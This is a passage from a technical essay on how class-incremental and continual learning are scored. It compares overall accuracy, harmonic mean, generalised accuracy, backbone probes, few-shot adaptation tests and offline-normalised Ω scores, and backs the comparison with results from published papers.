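Equal weights can also favour a learner that has forgotten nearly everything it had learned. Wu, Swaminathan and colleagues trained a network on 800 ImageNet classes and then added 40 in a single task. Their method, score fusion, trains a copy of the last part of the network on the new classes and combines its scores with the original's. Two settings control the balance between old and new classes, and the researchers chose different values for different measures.

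| Method | Base classes | New classes | Overall | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.01% | 87.63% | 4.18% | 43.82% |
| WA, a replay method | 52.33% | 31.40% | 51.33% | 41.87% |
| Score fusion, tuned for overall accuracy | 63.77% | 52.67% | 63.24% | 58.22% |
| Score fusion, tuned for equal weight | 57.73% | 82.40% | 58.90% | 70.06% |
| Offline reference | 63.94% | 61.00% | 63.80% | 62.47% |

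Plain fine-tuning scores higher than WA when base-set and new-task accuracy are weighted equally, although it has forgotten the 800 base classes and WA has kept more than half its accuracy on them. Overall accuracy has the opposite problem, because it can favour a model that has learned no new classes. A model with the offline reference's 63.94% on the base classes and 0% on the new ones would have an overall accuracy of 60.9%, two points higher than the version of score fusion that recognises 82% of the new images.

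Tang and colleagues wanted to avoid committing to one weight, so they defined a generalised accuracy with an adjustable weight α between 0 and 1. Let r be the size of the base set divided by the size of a later task (60/5 = 12 here), and m the number of later tasks so far:

G(α) = (α × r × b + m × n) / (α × r + m)

At α = 1, this score is overall accuracy. At α = 1/r, the base set counts as much as any one later task, which gives the equal-weight score. At α = 0, only the added classes count. After the last task, Lazy scores 51.0% at α = 1, 36.4% at α = 1/2, 9.4% at α = 1/12 and 0% at α = 0.

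For a single number, Tang and colleagues take the area under the curve of G(α) from α = 0 to α = 1. The area is itself a weighted average of b and n, in which the weight of the base set is

1 − (m/r) × ln(1 + r/m)

With m = 8 and r = 12, this weight is 0.39, compared with 0.60 in overall accuracy, so Lazy's area is 0.39 × 85, or about 33%. The area therefore still depends on a choice of weight, but the formula sets that weight instead of the number of base classes.

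| After the last task | Lazy | Greedy | Greedy-NF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on base classes | 85% | 0% | 0% |
| Accuracy on added classes | 0% | 12.5% | 100% |
| Overall accuracy | 51.0% | 5.0% | 40.0% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Equal weight per task | 9.4% | 11.1% | 88.9% |
| Area under G(α) | 33.0% | 7.6% | 61.2% |

Tang and colleagues then average the area over all nine tests, including the one after the base set, when there are no new classes to weigh. This gives Lazy 49.9%, almost the same as Greedy-NF. (The exact figure for Lazy is 50.5%. The published values match a sum over 13 values of α that counts α = 0 as zero after the base set, which lowers the score slightly.) Tang and colleagues emphasise that Lazy scores far below the best methods on this measure, which is true, but it still ranks above five of the 13 real methods. A learner that ignores every new class can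 outrank methods that learn some of them because the base set's weight, averaged over the nine tests, is still 59%, down from 77% in average incremental accuracy.

### What re-scoring changed

Tang and colleagues re-ran 14 published methods and scored them by both average incremental accuracy and averaged area. On miniImageNet, SAVC and NC-FSCIL had similar average incremental accuracy, at 66.7% and 67.9%. Their averaged areas differed more, at 56.4% and 60.9%, because SAVC averaged only 25.0% accuracy on the added classes, compared with 39.6% for NC-FSCIL.

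The ranking changed less than the gaps between methods did. NC-FSCIL came first on both measures. ALICE, which Peng and colleagues designed to balance old and new classes, rose from fourth place to second. C-FSCIL rose from twelfth to eighth, overtaking CLOM among others. CLOM had led C-FSCIL by 1.8 points on average incremental accuracy, although it averaged 10.3% on the added classes and C-FSCIL averaged 34.0%. The other 11 methods kept the same order among themselves. Average incremental accuracy was therefore enough to identify the best of these methods, but it was misleading about whether CLOM learns new classes.

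Tang and colleagues trained a vision transformer (a type of image network) on the base set, froze it and represented each new class by the average features of its few images. This baseline had an average incremental accuracy of 68.74%, higher than that of any of the 13 published methods, but averaged only 22.8% on the added classes. They then added a small module that draws on features from the network's middle layers, which are less specialised for the base classes. Accuracy on the added classes nearly doubled, to 43.0%, but average incremental accuracy rose by only 0.06 points, to 68.80%, because the module also reduced accuracy somewhat on the base classes. The averaged area rose by 4.3 points.

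On CIFAR-100, Peng and colleagues replaced the usual training objective with one that packs the images of each base class more tightly together in the feature space. Final accuracy rose from 46.2% to 49.5%, but the harmonic mean fell from 31.4% to 25.2%. When they also added extra layers during base training and discarded them afterwards, final accuracy stayed at 49.5% and the harmonic mean rose to 43.8%.

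Accuracy on the base classes (b) and the added classes (n) can be calculated from the harmonic mean and final accuracy, which on this benchmark is 0.6b + 0.4n. The model with a harmonic mean of 25.2% must have had about 72% on the base classes and 15% on the added ones. The model with 43.8% had about 59% and 35%. The equations also allow 30% and 78% for the second model, but that is implausible with five training images per new class. A designer who looked only at final accuracy would have considered the extra layers useless.

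Large base sets hide differences in new-class accuracy outside few-shot learning too. In *PASS++*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) put half of CIFAR-100 in the base set and added the rest in ten tasks of five classes, with full training data. Their method, also called PASS++, had an average incremental accuracy of 66.50%, compared with 64.94% for an earlier method, SSRE. But on the five classes of the last task, PASS++ reached 78.80% and SSRE 44.32%.

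Those five classes are 5% of the test images, so a 34.5-point gap on them accounts for only 1.7 points of the 2.6-point gap in final accuracy (57.69% against 55.10%). On the other 95 classes, the two methods were within a point of each other, at about 56.6% and 55.7%. The methods therefore differ at the end almost entirely in how well they learned the newest classes, but they would look similar in quality to a reader of the standard scores.

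### What recent few-shot papers report

Papers from 2025 and 2026 differ in how much they report about new classes. *Can Synthetic Images Conquer Forgetting?* (2025) reports overall accuracy after each task, its average over tasks, and performance drop, which is overall accuracy after the base set minus that after the last task. *Strategic Base Representation Learning via Feature Augmentations for Few-Shot Class Incremental Learning* (2025) reports its method FACL's average accuracy, performance drop and final improvement over a fine-tuned baseline. It also plots which classes its model confuses, and the plot shows better results for both old and new classes than ordinary training does.

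Lazy does score badly on performance drop, falling from 85% to 51%, or 34 points. Twelve of Tang and colleagues' 13 methods fell by less. But a lazy learner always loses 40% of its starting accuracy on this benchmark, so the lower it starts, the smaller its drop. One that started at 60% would fall by only 24 points, about as much as CEC did. In *MAGIC* (2026), a paper on classifying the nodes of a graph, a rival method had a smaller drop than MAGIC on one data set but much lower overall and final accuracy.

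*MAGIC* also reports accuracy on the added classes alone, both averaged over the tasks and after the last one. With one training example per new class, MAGIC had the highest overall scores on all five data sets, but on one of them another method did better on the added classes, which the overall scores alone do not show.

Wang, Chen and colleagues report the harmonic mean after every task alongside final accuracy, and the two measures conflict more sharply in their tables. On miniImageNet, FACL has a final accuracy of 58.63% and a harmonic mean of 34.22% after the last task. OrCo, a method that spreads the classes evenly through the feature space, has 56.04% and 51.44%. The calculation used above for Peng and colleagues' models gives FACL about 83% on the base classes and 22% on the added ones, and OrCo about 65% and 43%. The calculated figure for OrCo agrees with the 42.55% that Wang, Chen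 and colleagues report for its accuracy on the added classes. FACL therefore has the higher final accuracy even though it recognises only about half as many images of new classes as OrCo.

*Learning While Inferring* (2026) reports accuracy on all the classes seen, along with a harmonic mean taken over individual classes instead of two groups. For C classes with accuracies a_1 to a_C, the harmonic mean is C / (1/a_1 + … + 1/a_C). This is a much stricter test. If 99 classes have 80% accuracy and one has 1%, the ordinary mean is 79.2% and the harmonic mean is 44.7%. If accuracy is 0% on even one very difficult class, the harmonic mean is 0.

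### The case for a heavy base set

Zhao and colleagues agree that overall accuracy depends too much on the base classes, but they doubt that the harmonic mean solves the problem, because high base-set accuracy still raises it. This effect is limited. With 20% accuracy on the added classes, raising base-set accuracy from 60% to 85% lifts the harmonic mean from 30.0% to 32.4%, and the harmonic mean can never exceed twice the lower of the two accuracies.

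They propose two ratios instead. The first divides average accuracy on the base classes by average accuracy on the added classes, and the second divides accuracy on the newest task by accuracy on the earlier added tasks. The second ratio shows an imbalance that the harmonic mean hides when it pools all the added classes. After the last task on miniImageNet, NC-FSCIL's accuracy was 27.7% on the 35 classes added in earlier tasks, which implies about 56% on the newest five. However, a model with 20% accuracy on every class has a perfect score of 1 on both ratios, so they are useful only alongside a measure of the model's accuracy.

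Each of these scores implicitly weights accuracy on new classes against accuracy on old ones. Peng and colleagues' model scores about 72% on the base classes and 15% on the added ones. In final accuracy, one point on the added classes counts as much as 0.67 points on the base classes. The equivalent is about 1.6 points in the area under G(α) and 8 when each task has equal weight. In the harmonic mean it is (b/n)², where b and n are the base and added accuracies, which is about 22 for this model. These weights differ by a factor of more than 30, and there is no mathematical reason to treat one of them as correct. Tang and colleagues explicitly offer generalised accuracy as an addition to the usual scores, not a replacement.

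Supporters of overall accuracy defend the weight it gives base and new classes because it counts every image equally. By the same reasoning, if users mostly encounter base classes, the base set deserves even more weight than overall accuracy gives it. A shop that adds a few rare products to its scanner would be right to reject an update that misreads the common ones.

FACL has higher overall accuracy than OrCo if more than about 53% of the images come from base classes, and lower accuracy if fewer do. If 90% of the images come from base classes, FACL would be right on about 77% of all images and OrCo on 63%. If 30% do, FACL would be right on 40% and OrCo on 49%.

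The usual benchmarks, however, put 50% or 60% of the classes in the base set to give the backbone enough to train on, not to match the mix of classes users will meet. Overall accuracy weights the base and added classes by these benchmark shares. With separate accuracies for the two groups, users can apply the shares they expect instead.

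## Whether high new-task accuracy shows that the model has learned

A model that adds one class at a time can reach 100% new-task accuracy without learning to recognise anything, by labelling every image as the newest class. The scores of 1.000 on new bird species in the 2018 experiments probably came at least partly from this.

Larger tasks weaken the effect without removing it. To get an image of a new class right, a model has to place it in the new task instead of an old one, and then pick the right class within the task. New-task accuracy is therefore a product:

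a(t,t) = s × d

New-task accuracy is s × d, where s is the share of the new task's test images that the model assigns to any of that task's classes, and d is the share of those images that it assigns to the right class. When the task has one class, d is always 100%. Suppose two models learn a task of five classes and both have a d of 90%. One is biased and never predicts an old class, so its s is 100% and its new-task accuracy is 90%. The other is balanced and mistakes a third of the new images for old classes, so its new-task accuracy is 60%. The biased model is no better at telling the five new classes apart, and it scores 30 points higher only because it never predicts an old class.

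Low new-task accuracy has fewer alternative explanations than high new-task accuracy. Zhu and colleagues froze a backbone after the base set and assigned each image to the class whose average features were closest to the image's own. This classifier did well on old classes and badly on each new group. It confused the new classes with one another (low d) and with old classes (low s).

Lillo and Cheney (2025), in *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning*, compared activation functions, the formulas that a network's units apply to their inputs. Their benchmark alternates tasks of five CIFAR-100 classes with tasks of one class, and they focused their evaluation on the five-class tasks. Accuracy while learning averaged 4.76% for networks with the common ReLU function and 57.01% for networks with the best alternative. A score below 5% on such small tasks is strong evidence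 that a network has stopped learning. But a high score can come from memorisation alone, as when the best networks in the same study reached 98% on CIFAR images with random labels. New-task accuracy avoids this problem because it uses test images that the model has not trained on.

### Why the head favours recent classes

Ordinary sequential training raises s whether or not the backbone learns anything useful. For an image with features x, each training step changes the head's weights for class k by

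−η × (p_k − y_k) × x

where η is the learning rate, and p_k and y_k have the same meaning as in EWC's importance estimate. On an image of a new class, y_k is 0 for every old class, so the step subtracts a little of x from each old class's weights. This lowers the old classes' scores on any image with similar features, including images of the old classes themselves. The weights of the correct new class move the other way.

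*New Insights on Relieving Task-Recency Bias for Online Class Incremental Learning* (2023) traces the bias to this imbalance between penalties and rewards. Replay reduces the bias but seldom removes it, because a small store contains few images that push the old classes' weights back up.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Large Scale Incremental Learning*, tested how much of the loss in accuracy comes from the head. They trained a network on CIFAR-100 in five tasks of 20 classes, with distillation and a store of 2,000 old images. By the last task, the store held 25 images per old class, while each new class had 500. The final network strongly favoured the newest 20 classes. When they froze the backbone and retrained only the head on all the training images, accuracy on the 100 classes rose by about 20 points. They attributed the remaining gap between this network and the offline reference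 to bias in the backbone.

The BiC method leaves the scores of old classes unchanged and replaces each new class's score o with α × o + β. It fits α and β on a small set of images, balanced between old and new classes, that is held out from the main training. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes in ten tasks, BiC's final accuracy was 18.5 points higher than that of EEIL, the better of the two earlier replay methods in the comparison.

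A correction that lowers the new classes' scores can reduce new-task accuracy but cannot raise it. If α is positive, the new classes keep their order among themselves, so no new image can move from wrong to right, while some that the model classified correctly may now go to old classes. The correction seems to harm learning if judged by new-task accuracy alone, although the backbone has not changed and the classifier as a whole is much better.

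Researchers still treat the bias toward recent tasks as a problem. *Natural Gradient Descent for Online Continual Learning* (2026) lists several remedies, including calculating the training error only over the classes in the current batch and replacing the head with a comparison to each class's average features. But reducing the bias does not guarantee a better classifier. In the comparison by Masana and colleagues, iCaRL removed most of the bias by using average features but scored 43.5%, while LUCIR scored 47.3% even though it still favoured recent tasks.

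### Learning in the head and learning in the backbone

Even without recency bias, new-task accuracy does not show which part of the network learned, because a new head on an unchanged backbone may be enough for a good score. Kim and Han (2023), in *On the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma of Class-Incremental Learning*, therefore tested the backbone separately. They used ImageNet with a base set of 500 classes and five later tasks of 100 classes each, and most methods could store 20 images per old class. After each task, they froze the backbone and trained a new head on the complete training data for all 1,000 classes. The resulting accuracy measures how good the features are when the head is as good as possible.

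The table gives that accuracy for the backbone after the base set and after the last task, then the usual scores of the model with its own head.

| Method | First backbone, new head | Last backbone, new head | Average incremental accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential training with replay | 60.4% | 52.2% | 41.4% | 31.5% |
| iCaRL | 61.8% | 53.9% | 31.5% | 17.2% |
| LUCIR | 62.1% | 62.8% | 55.6% | 41.0% |
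| SSIL | 62.5% | 63.5% | 65.8% | 59.8% |
| POD | 62.9% | 62.6% | 66.3% | 58.6% |
| AANet | 62.5% | 62.8% | 57.1% | 43.3% |
| AFC | 62.9% | 62.9% | 66.4% | 59.0% |
| DER | 60.0% | 66.9% | 69.1% | 63.8% |
| Frozen backbone | 62.9% | 62.9% | 67.2% | 60.5% |
| Offline reference | 60.4% | 70.8% | 72.8% | 70.8% |

LUCIR, SSIL, POD, AANet and AFC limit changes to the backbone, mostly through distillation. Their final backbones scored about 62% to 63%, within a point of their first ones, even though they had trained on 500 more classes. The offline backbone improved by more than ten points over the same classes. Even with an ideal head, the five methods would have ended seven or eight points below the offline backbone.

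Unchanged total accuracy could hide a gain on new classes and an equal loss on old ones. Kim and Han checked for this by measuring accuracy on each group of classes separately, again with a new head. AFC's accuracy hardly changed on any group. LUCIR and AANet improved slightly on each group when they trained on it but lost the gain soon afterwards. Any success AFC had on new classes therefore came mainly from fitting a head to features it had already learned from the 500 base classes.

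Kim and Han then tested a model whose backbone was frozen after the base set. For each task, they trained only the head's weights for the 100 new classes, with no old images and about 10 passes through the data instead of the usual 90 to 120. At the end they joined the separately trained weights into one head. Although its features could not change after the base set, this model beat every earlier method they tested except DER, with an average incremental accuracy of 67.2% and a final accuracy of 60.5%. DER adds a complete new backbone for every task and keeps the old ones, and is unrelated to the replay method DER++.

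The table also shows the opposite mismatch. LUCIR and AFC ended with almost equally good backbones, but their final accuracies were 41.0% and 59.0%, almost entirely because of differences in their heads.

AFC's backbone improves little even without a large base set that might make further feature learning unnecessary. When Kim and Han repeated the test with ten equal tasks of 100 classes, AFC's backbone improved only from 42.1% to 48.8%, while DER's reached 64.8% and the offline reference 70.8%. A large base set does, however, make such a small improvement easier to miss.

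The test requires the whole data set, which an incremental learner does not have, so its results describe the backbone rather than the performance of a usable system. This requirement may be one reason many papers still rely on simpler scores. *Dynamic LoRA-Experts and Prototype-Ensemble Matching for Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) cites Kim and Han's warning but uses new-task accuracy as its proxy for plasticity, without retraining any heads.

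### What the model could do before the task arrived

A good score on a new task may also reflect abilities that the model had before it trained on the task. Measuring those abilities requires the model's accuracy before that training, which a class-incremental model's own head cannot provide. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, used a linear probe instead, a single-layer head trained on the frozen backbone's features for one task. They divided miniImageNet into 20 tasks of five classes, trained a network on 19 of them in sequence without protection against forgetting, and probed the backbone after every task. Each probe chose only among the five classes of its task.

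Probe accuracy on a task was already well above chance before the network trained on it, because features from earlier tasks were useful for it. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues therefore measured forgetting as a share of what the task had added:

relative forgetting = [a(j,j) − a(j+n,j)] / [a(j,j) − a(j−1,j)]

where a is probe accuracy, j is the task and n is the number of tasks learned since. (The relative measures described earlier divide by the model's full accuracy on the task instead.) Suppose probe accuracy is 60% before the task, 70% right after it and 61% some tasks later. The loss is only nine points, but it is 90% of what the task taught the backbone.

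In their experiment, the backbone soon lost nearly everything it had gained from each task except the first few, just as the trained head did. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) reproduced the pattern on CIFAR-100, where probe accuracy on the fifth task quickly fell back to what it had been before the network trained on that task.

Hess, Verwimp and colleagues also trained a second network on the same sequence with one task left out. By the end, both networks had almost the same probe accuracy on the omitted task, so the first network could have reached its accuracy through what it learned from the other tasks. A probe accuracy of 60% at the end of training therefore does not prove that a network has retained anything specific to the task.

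A network can also reach high accuracy on every task with features that do not combine well. In Hess, Jha and colleagues' *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026), a network first learned to tell odd from even digits on clean images, then small digits (0 to 4) from large ones on noisy images. It was then tested on telling odd from even digits on noisy images, which requires combining the two abilities.

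To rule out forgetting, Hess, Jha and colleagues kept a copy of the backbone after each task and trained a probe on the combined features of all the copies. The probe did better than plain sequential training but worse than a network trained on both tasks at once. Their explanation is that a network tends to learn only the simplest features that solve the current task, so it may never learn features that would work for both. They found a similar gap when they split ordinary image data at random into four chunks, so that the kind of data stayed the same. A model could have excellent new-task accuracy and no forgetting, and still fall short of the offline reference.

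### Three tests of the same language models

In *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues measured forgetting and learning in three ways to see whether the verdicts agreed. They trained ten language models on sequences of 5 to 15 tasks, such as sorting texts by topic, identifying what a customer wants, or naming the relation between two things mentioned in a sentence. Each model then took three tests:

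- The trained head is the output layer that learned along with the backbone. Its accuracy reflects the answers that users would get.
- The probe is a linear classifier newly trained on the frozen features. It shows what a new head could recover.
- The classifier-free test sorts the features into clusters without using labels, then matches the clusters to classes as well as possible. It measures how clearly the backbone itself separates the classes.

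For each test, they calculated backward transfer and a learning gain, a(i,i) − a(i−1,i), the change in accuracy on task i from just before to just after training on it.

| | Change on old tasks since learning them | Gain on a new task | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained head | Severe loss | Can exceed 80 points | −0.13 |
| Probe | Close to zero | Under 5 points on average | −0.19 |
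| Classifier-free test | Moderate loss | Moderate | −0.74 |

The models learn a great deal and forget most of it when measured by the trained head, but learn little and forget almost nothing when measured by the probe. The trained head gains so much because, before a task arrives, it has no useful outputs for the task's classes and scores about zero on them. Adding those outputs then counts as learning even if the backbone could already separate the classes.

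A negative correlation between retention and learning means that models that keep more also learn less. For the trained head and the probe, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others, and weak on average. For the classifier-free test, it was negative in all 150 combinations of model, clustering method and score. Kim, Lee and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between stability and plasticity persists in the backbone, even where a method appears to have overcome it when tested with the trained head.

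The correlation needs some caution, as they point out, because accuracy right after training, a(i,i), raises the gain and lowers backward transfer. Chance variation in a(i,i) alone would therefore produce a negative correlation. However, the same applies to the trained head and the probe, and their correlations are much weaker. The 150 combinations also share models and data, so they are a check on the choice of method, not 150 separate confirmations.

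Kim, Lee and colleagues next froze each trained backbone and retrained only the output layer. Jointly trained models, their offline reference, averaged 96.38%.

| Method | Final accuracy | After retraining the head | Share of the gap to the reference recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential fine-tuning | 11.07% | 74.73% | 74.6% |
| L2KD | 40.72% | 95.56% | 98.5% |
| LAMOL_KD | 40.63% | 94.14% | 96.0% |
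| PCLL | 41.63% | 94.51% | 96.6% |

Nearly all of the apparent forgetting disappeared for the three methods that use replay or distillation. About a quarter of the gap remained for plain fine-tuning, mostly on particular data sets. On FewRel, a data set of relations between things named in sentences, the gap for plain fine-tuning was still about 44 points.

These recovery figures are generous because the head trained on each task's own data just before the test on that task, which probably comes close to identifying the task for the model. Kim, Lee and colleagues describe the procedure as a diagnostic, not a method for practical use. In a more realistic version, they retrained the head once with about one stored example per class, which raised one Llama model's final accuracy by an average of 23.8 points.

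Retraining the head also changed the new-task results. When they retrained it before both measurements, so that the model started with working outputs for the new classes, the gain on relation tasks fell by about 30 to 40 points on average. In one case it fell from 94.39 points to 4.92. In that case, the backbone could already do nearly all of the task, and almost the whole gain had come from adding outputs. On topic and intent tasks, the gain hardly changed for three of the four methods. A high gain measured with the trained head therefore reflected real learning on some data and very little on other data, and that head's scores could not distinguish the two cases.

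### Learning from a few examples

Another way to test whether a model can still learn is to give it a little data from a task it has not trained on. Inamdar, Milenia and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation*, did this with handwritten digits and CIFAR-100 in sequences of up to 20 tasks. They saved the model after each task and tested it on every task, past and future, both without further training and after ten training steps on 1, 2, 5 or 10 examples.

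New-task accuracy was roughly the same for all methods, and on the most common benchmarks many were close to the maximum. Accuracy on future tasks after ten examples differed much more. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adapted well in a sequence of five digit tasks, but in longer sequences its ability to adapt declined sharply after the first few tasks. A model trained without any protection against forgetting remained among the most adaptable. EWC's penalty on weight changes accumulates as tasks arrive, which would explain the decline. With full training data, EWC still reached high accuracy on each new task, so the decline did not show up in new-task accuracy.

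The same procedure changed the conclusion about forgetting. Without extra examples, the unprotected model often scored near chance on old tasks. After five examples, its accuracy was close to its earlier level and to that of methods that store old data. It improved much more on old tasks than on tasks it had never seen, so it was recovering earlier knowledge, not just learning fast. This agrees with Ashley and colleagues' finding that a network can relearn quickly after its accuracy has collapsed.

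Accuracy after a fixed number of examples does not show how quickly the model improved. Inamdar and colleagues therefore define per-shot plasticity. Let l_k be the model's error after k examples, up to a maximum of K. They rescale the errors so that the worst is 1 and the best is 0:

e_k = (l_k − lowest error) / (highest error − lowest error)

Per-shot plasticity is the area under the curve of e_k from 0 to K, divided by K. Lower scores mean faster adaptation. The paper's printed formula subtracts the lowest error only once from the whole area, which can produce scores above 1. The version here follows the paper's description, in which scores lie between 0 and 1.

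Suppose two models both start with an error of 80% and reach 20% after ten examples:

| Examples | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | Per-shot plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model's error | 80% | 30% | 25% | 20% | 20% | 0.08 |
| Slow model's error | 80% | 75% | 70% | 50% | 20% | 0.51 |

The models have the same accuracy before adaptation and the same accuracy after ten examples, and only the score shows that the fast model needs far less data. But because the score rescales each curve to its own range, it doesn't measure how much a model improves. A model whose error falls from 80% to 79% after one example and then stays there scores 0.05, which is better than the fast model's score. Per-shot plasticity is therefore useful only when reported with the accuracies.

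By this measure, the unprotected model adapted fastest. Replay methods reached high accuracy after ten examples, but they adapted more slowly than methods that restrict weight changes. For most methods the score stayed flat over the sequence, so they did not become better at learning with experience.

Two features of the experiments limit the comparison. They used task-incremental and domain-incremental tests, in which recency bias between tasks matters less and new-task accuracy reaches its ceiling more easily than in class-incremental tests. Inamdar and colleagues also used different learning rates for different methods when adapting to the few examples, such as 0.1 for EWC and 0.003 for DER++ on rotated digits. Some of the differences in speed may therefore reflect the learning rates.

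### The case for judging only the deployed model

Supporters of overall accuracy would reply that where in the network the learning took place makes no difference to users. Zhou and colleagues call accuracy after the last task a proper measure for all the classes together. Kim, Lee and colleagues, despite their criticism, agree that task accuracy should be measured on the trained head, since a probe measures a classifier that nobody has deployed. On this view, a model that needs five examples to recover an old skill has forgotten it for practical purposes, because a user who asks about an old class gets the wrong answer now.

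Recency bias does not undermine this position, because overall accuracy already penalises a model that gives new labels to old images. A frozen backbone does not undermine it either, if it works. Kim and Han regard the success of their frozen model as a sign that the usual scores are misleading. A practitioner could equally see it as an effective method that trains quickly, stores no old images and has higher final accuracy than most of the more complicated methods.

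Results with strong pre-trained backbones support the practitioner. *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (2024) finds that frozen pre-trained features consistently match the best features that keep changing during incremental training. *Episodic looking* (2026) notes that a frozen encoder combined with average class features can compete with leading methods on some class-incremental problems. If the pre-trained features already separate the new classes, the backbone may have little to learn.

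The argument is weaker when the backbone starts from a narrow base. Kim and Han's frozen model ended ten points below the offline reference, and improving the head alone could not have closed most of that gap. *EFC++* (2025) finds that suppressing plasticity significantly lowers accuracy in "cold start" sequences, which lack a large first task. *Advancing Analytic Class-Incremental Learning through Vision-Language Calibration* (2026) describes a pre-trained image model whose added weights were trained only on the first task. It reached 90.62% when CIFAR was split into ten tasks, but 3.36% when it was split into 20. The paper attributes the collapse to features so specialised for the first task that they could not represent the later ones.

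Whether a frozen backbone is enough therefore depends on how closely future data will resemble what the backbone has already seen, and accuracy on past tasks cannot guarantee a close resemblance. The activity-sensor trial in *Gated Adaptation for Continual Learning in Human Activity Recognition* favoured freezing, but the paper notes that this assumes features that transfer reasonably well to new users. If new users differed greatly from those in the pre-training data, unfreezing part of the backbone could work better, according to the paper. A developer who plans to add more tasks can test for this in advance by adapting the current model to a few examples of the data expected next.

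## What score a perfect learner should get

Kemker and colleagues divided Ω_base and Ω_all by an offline accuracy so that results on different data sets could be compared. Offline accuracy was 62.1% on the birds and 46.1% on the sounds, so an accuracy of 45% would be poor on the birds and nearly perfect on the sounds.

A learner that does as well as offline training should then score 1. Its actual score depends on which offline accuracy is used as the denominator, and papers that report Ω_all have used at least three different ones.

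### Three references for the same learner

- The base-set reference of Kemker and colleagues is offline accuracy on the base set.
- The all-data reference, which Kemker and Kanan used for FearNet, is the accuracy of one network trained on all the data.
- The per-step reference changes at every test. Hayes, Kemker and colleagues, in *New Metrics and Experimental Paradigms for Continual Learning*, divide each overall accuracy by that of an offline model trained on all the data up to that point.

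Suppose offline accuracy is 80% on 50 base classes and falls to 76, 72, 68, 65 and 62% as five tasks of ten classes each are added, because more classes make the test harder. A learner that matches the offline model at every step has an average overall accuracy of 68.6% over the five later tests. Its Ω_all is 68.6/80 = 0.86 with the base-set reference, 68.6/62 = 1.11 with the all-data reference and 1.00 with the per-step reference. The table also includes two of the imagined learners from earlier, learner 3, which scores 60% on every class, and learner 1, which scores 80% on the base set and 0% on the other classes.

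| | Mean overall accuracy | Base-set reference | All-data reference | Per-step reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the offline model | 68.6% | 0.86 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Learner 3 | 60.0% | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Learner 1 | 51.7% | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

Learner 1, which learned nothing after the base set, scores 0.83 with the all-data reference. The ideal learner gets almost the same score with the base-set reference, so a reader who compared the two scores across papers would badly misjudge both learners.

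Within one experiment, dividing every method's accuracy by the same constant doesn't change the ranking. Dividing each step's accuracy by a reference for that step can change it, because a point of accuracy counts for more when the reference is low. For example, a learner with overall accuracies of 75, 69, 61, 52 and 45% scores higher than one with 61, 60, 60, 60 and 59% on the base-set reference (0.755 against 0.750) but lower on the per-step reference (0.874 against 0.879).

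The published results seem to contain a real case. On CUB-200, the FearNet paper and the earlier experiments without a size limit report the same Ω_new for GeppNet (0.558) and for FEL (0.976), suggesting that both papers used the same training runs. But Ω_all is lower in the FearNet paper, at 0.645 instead of 0.675 for GeppNet and 0.641 instead of 0.672 for FEL. Ω_base is lower by about the same proportion, as it would be if the FearNet paper had divided by a reference 4% to 5% higher.

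The definition in the 2018 paper is also ambiguous. "Accuracy on the base set" could mean the accuracy of a network trained only on the base classes, as in the example, or of one trained on all 100 classes and tested on base-class images. The second network would choose among all 100 classes, and its accuracy on the base images would be nearer 62% than 80%. The base-set reference would then give almost the same scores as the all-data reference.

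### Scores above 1

Kemker and Kanan wrote that Ω_base and Ω_all exceed 1 only if the learner is more accurate than the offline model. The learner above that scored 1.11 is a counterexample, since it only equals the offline model. Its score exceeds 1 because the all-data reference comes from the hardest test, with all the classes, while the learner's average includes easier tests with fewer classes.

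The version of FearNet with an oracle that always picks the right memory has an Ω_all of 1.002 on CIFAR-100, probably because Ω_all divides the accuracy on every test by the offline accuracy on all 100 classes, which is 69.9%. The score corresponds to an average accuracy of 70.0% over 50 tests, which covered from 51 to 100 classes. An offline network would presumably have scored well above 69.9% on the tests with 51 or 60 classes, so 1.002 does not show that FearNet kept up with offline training. For the same reason, the ordinary FearNet's score of 0.947 does not show that it came close to offline training.

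Other scores above 1 have other causes. GeppNet+STM's Ω_base of 1.007 on AudioSet may be noise. If the reference was near 46%, the excess is about 0.3 percentage points, or nine sound clips out of some 2,760. Learning without Forgetting had an Ω_base of 1.09 in the chest-scan experiments of Elskhawy and colleagues. The offline network learned all five organs together, whereas the incremental one learned the spinal cord first and by itself, which may have helped it. Offline training is a sensible standard, but it isn't guaranteed to be the best training for every class.

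With the per-step reference, a score above 1 does mean that the learner beat the offline model on at least one test. *Continual Learning with Deep Streaming Regularized Discriminant Analysis*, which uses this reference on ImageNet, calls such cases rare in practice. Hayes and colleagues attribute them to a weak offline model and recommend a heavily optimised, state-of-the-art network for the role. (Their own comparison, on a small set of household objects, used a small one.)

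### New-task accuracy without a reference

The original formula for Ω_new does not normalize accuracy, so the score depends on how hard the new data is. In the two-modality experiments, elastic weight consolidation (EWC) scored 0.588 when it learned the birds second and 0.369 when it learned the sounds second. The 0.369 is less poor than it looks, because offline accuracy on the same sounds was only 46.1%. The table compares Ω_new with offline accuracy for EWC and for FearNet, which learned one class at a time.

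| | Ω_new as published | Offline accuracy | Ω_new divided by it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC, birds after sounds | 0.588 | 62.1% | 0.95 |
| EWC, sounds after birds | 0.369 | 46.1% | 0.80 |
| FearNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.824 | 69.9% | 1.18 |
| FearNet, CUB-200 | 0.598 | 59.8% | 1.00 |
| FearNet, AudioSet | 0.455 | 45.8% | 0.99 |

When its new-task scores are divided by the offline learner's accuracy, FearNet is at or above the offline level on all three data sets. Its published score on new sounds is little more than half its score on new CIFAR-100 classes, but most of that difference comes from the data.

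The bias towards recent classes remains after division. FEL's 0.976 on new bird species would become 1.63, which mostly measures how readily FEL gives the newest label.

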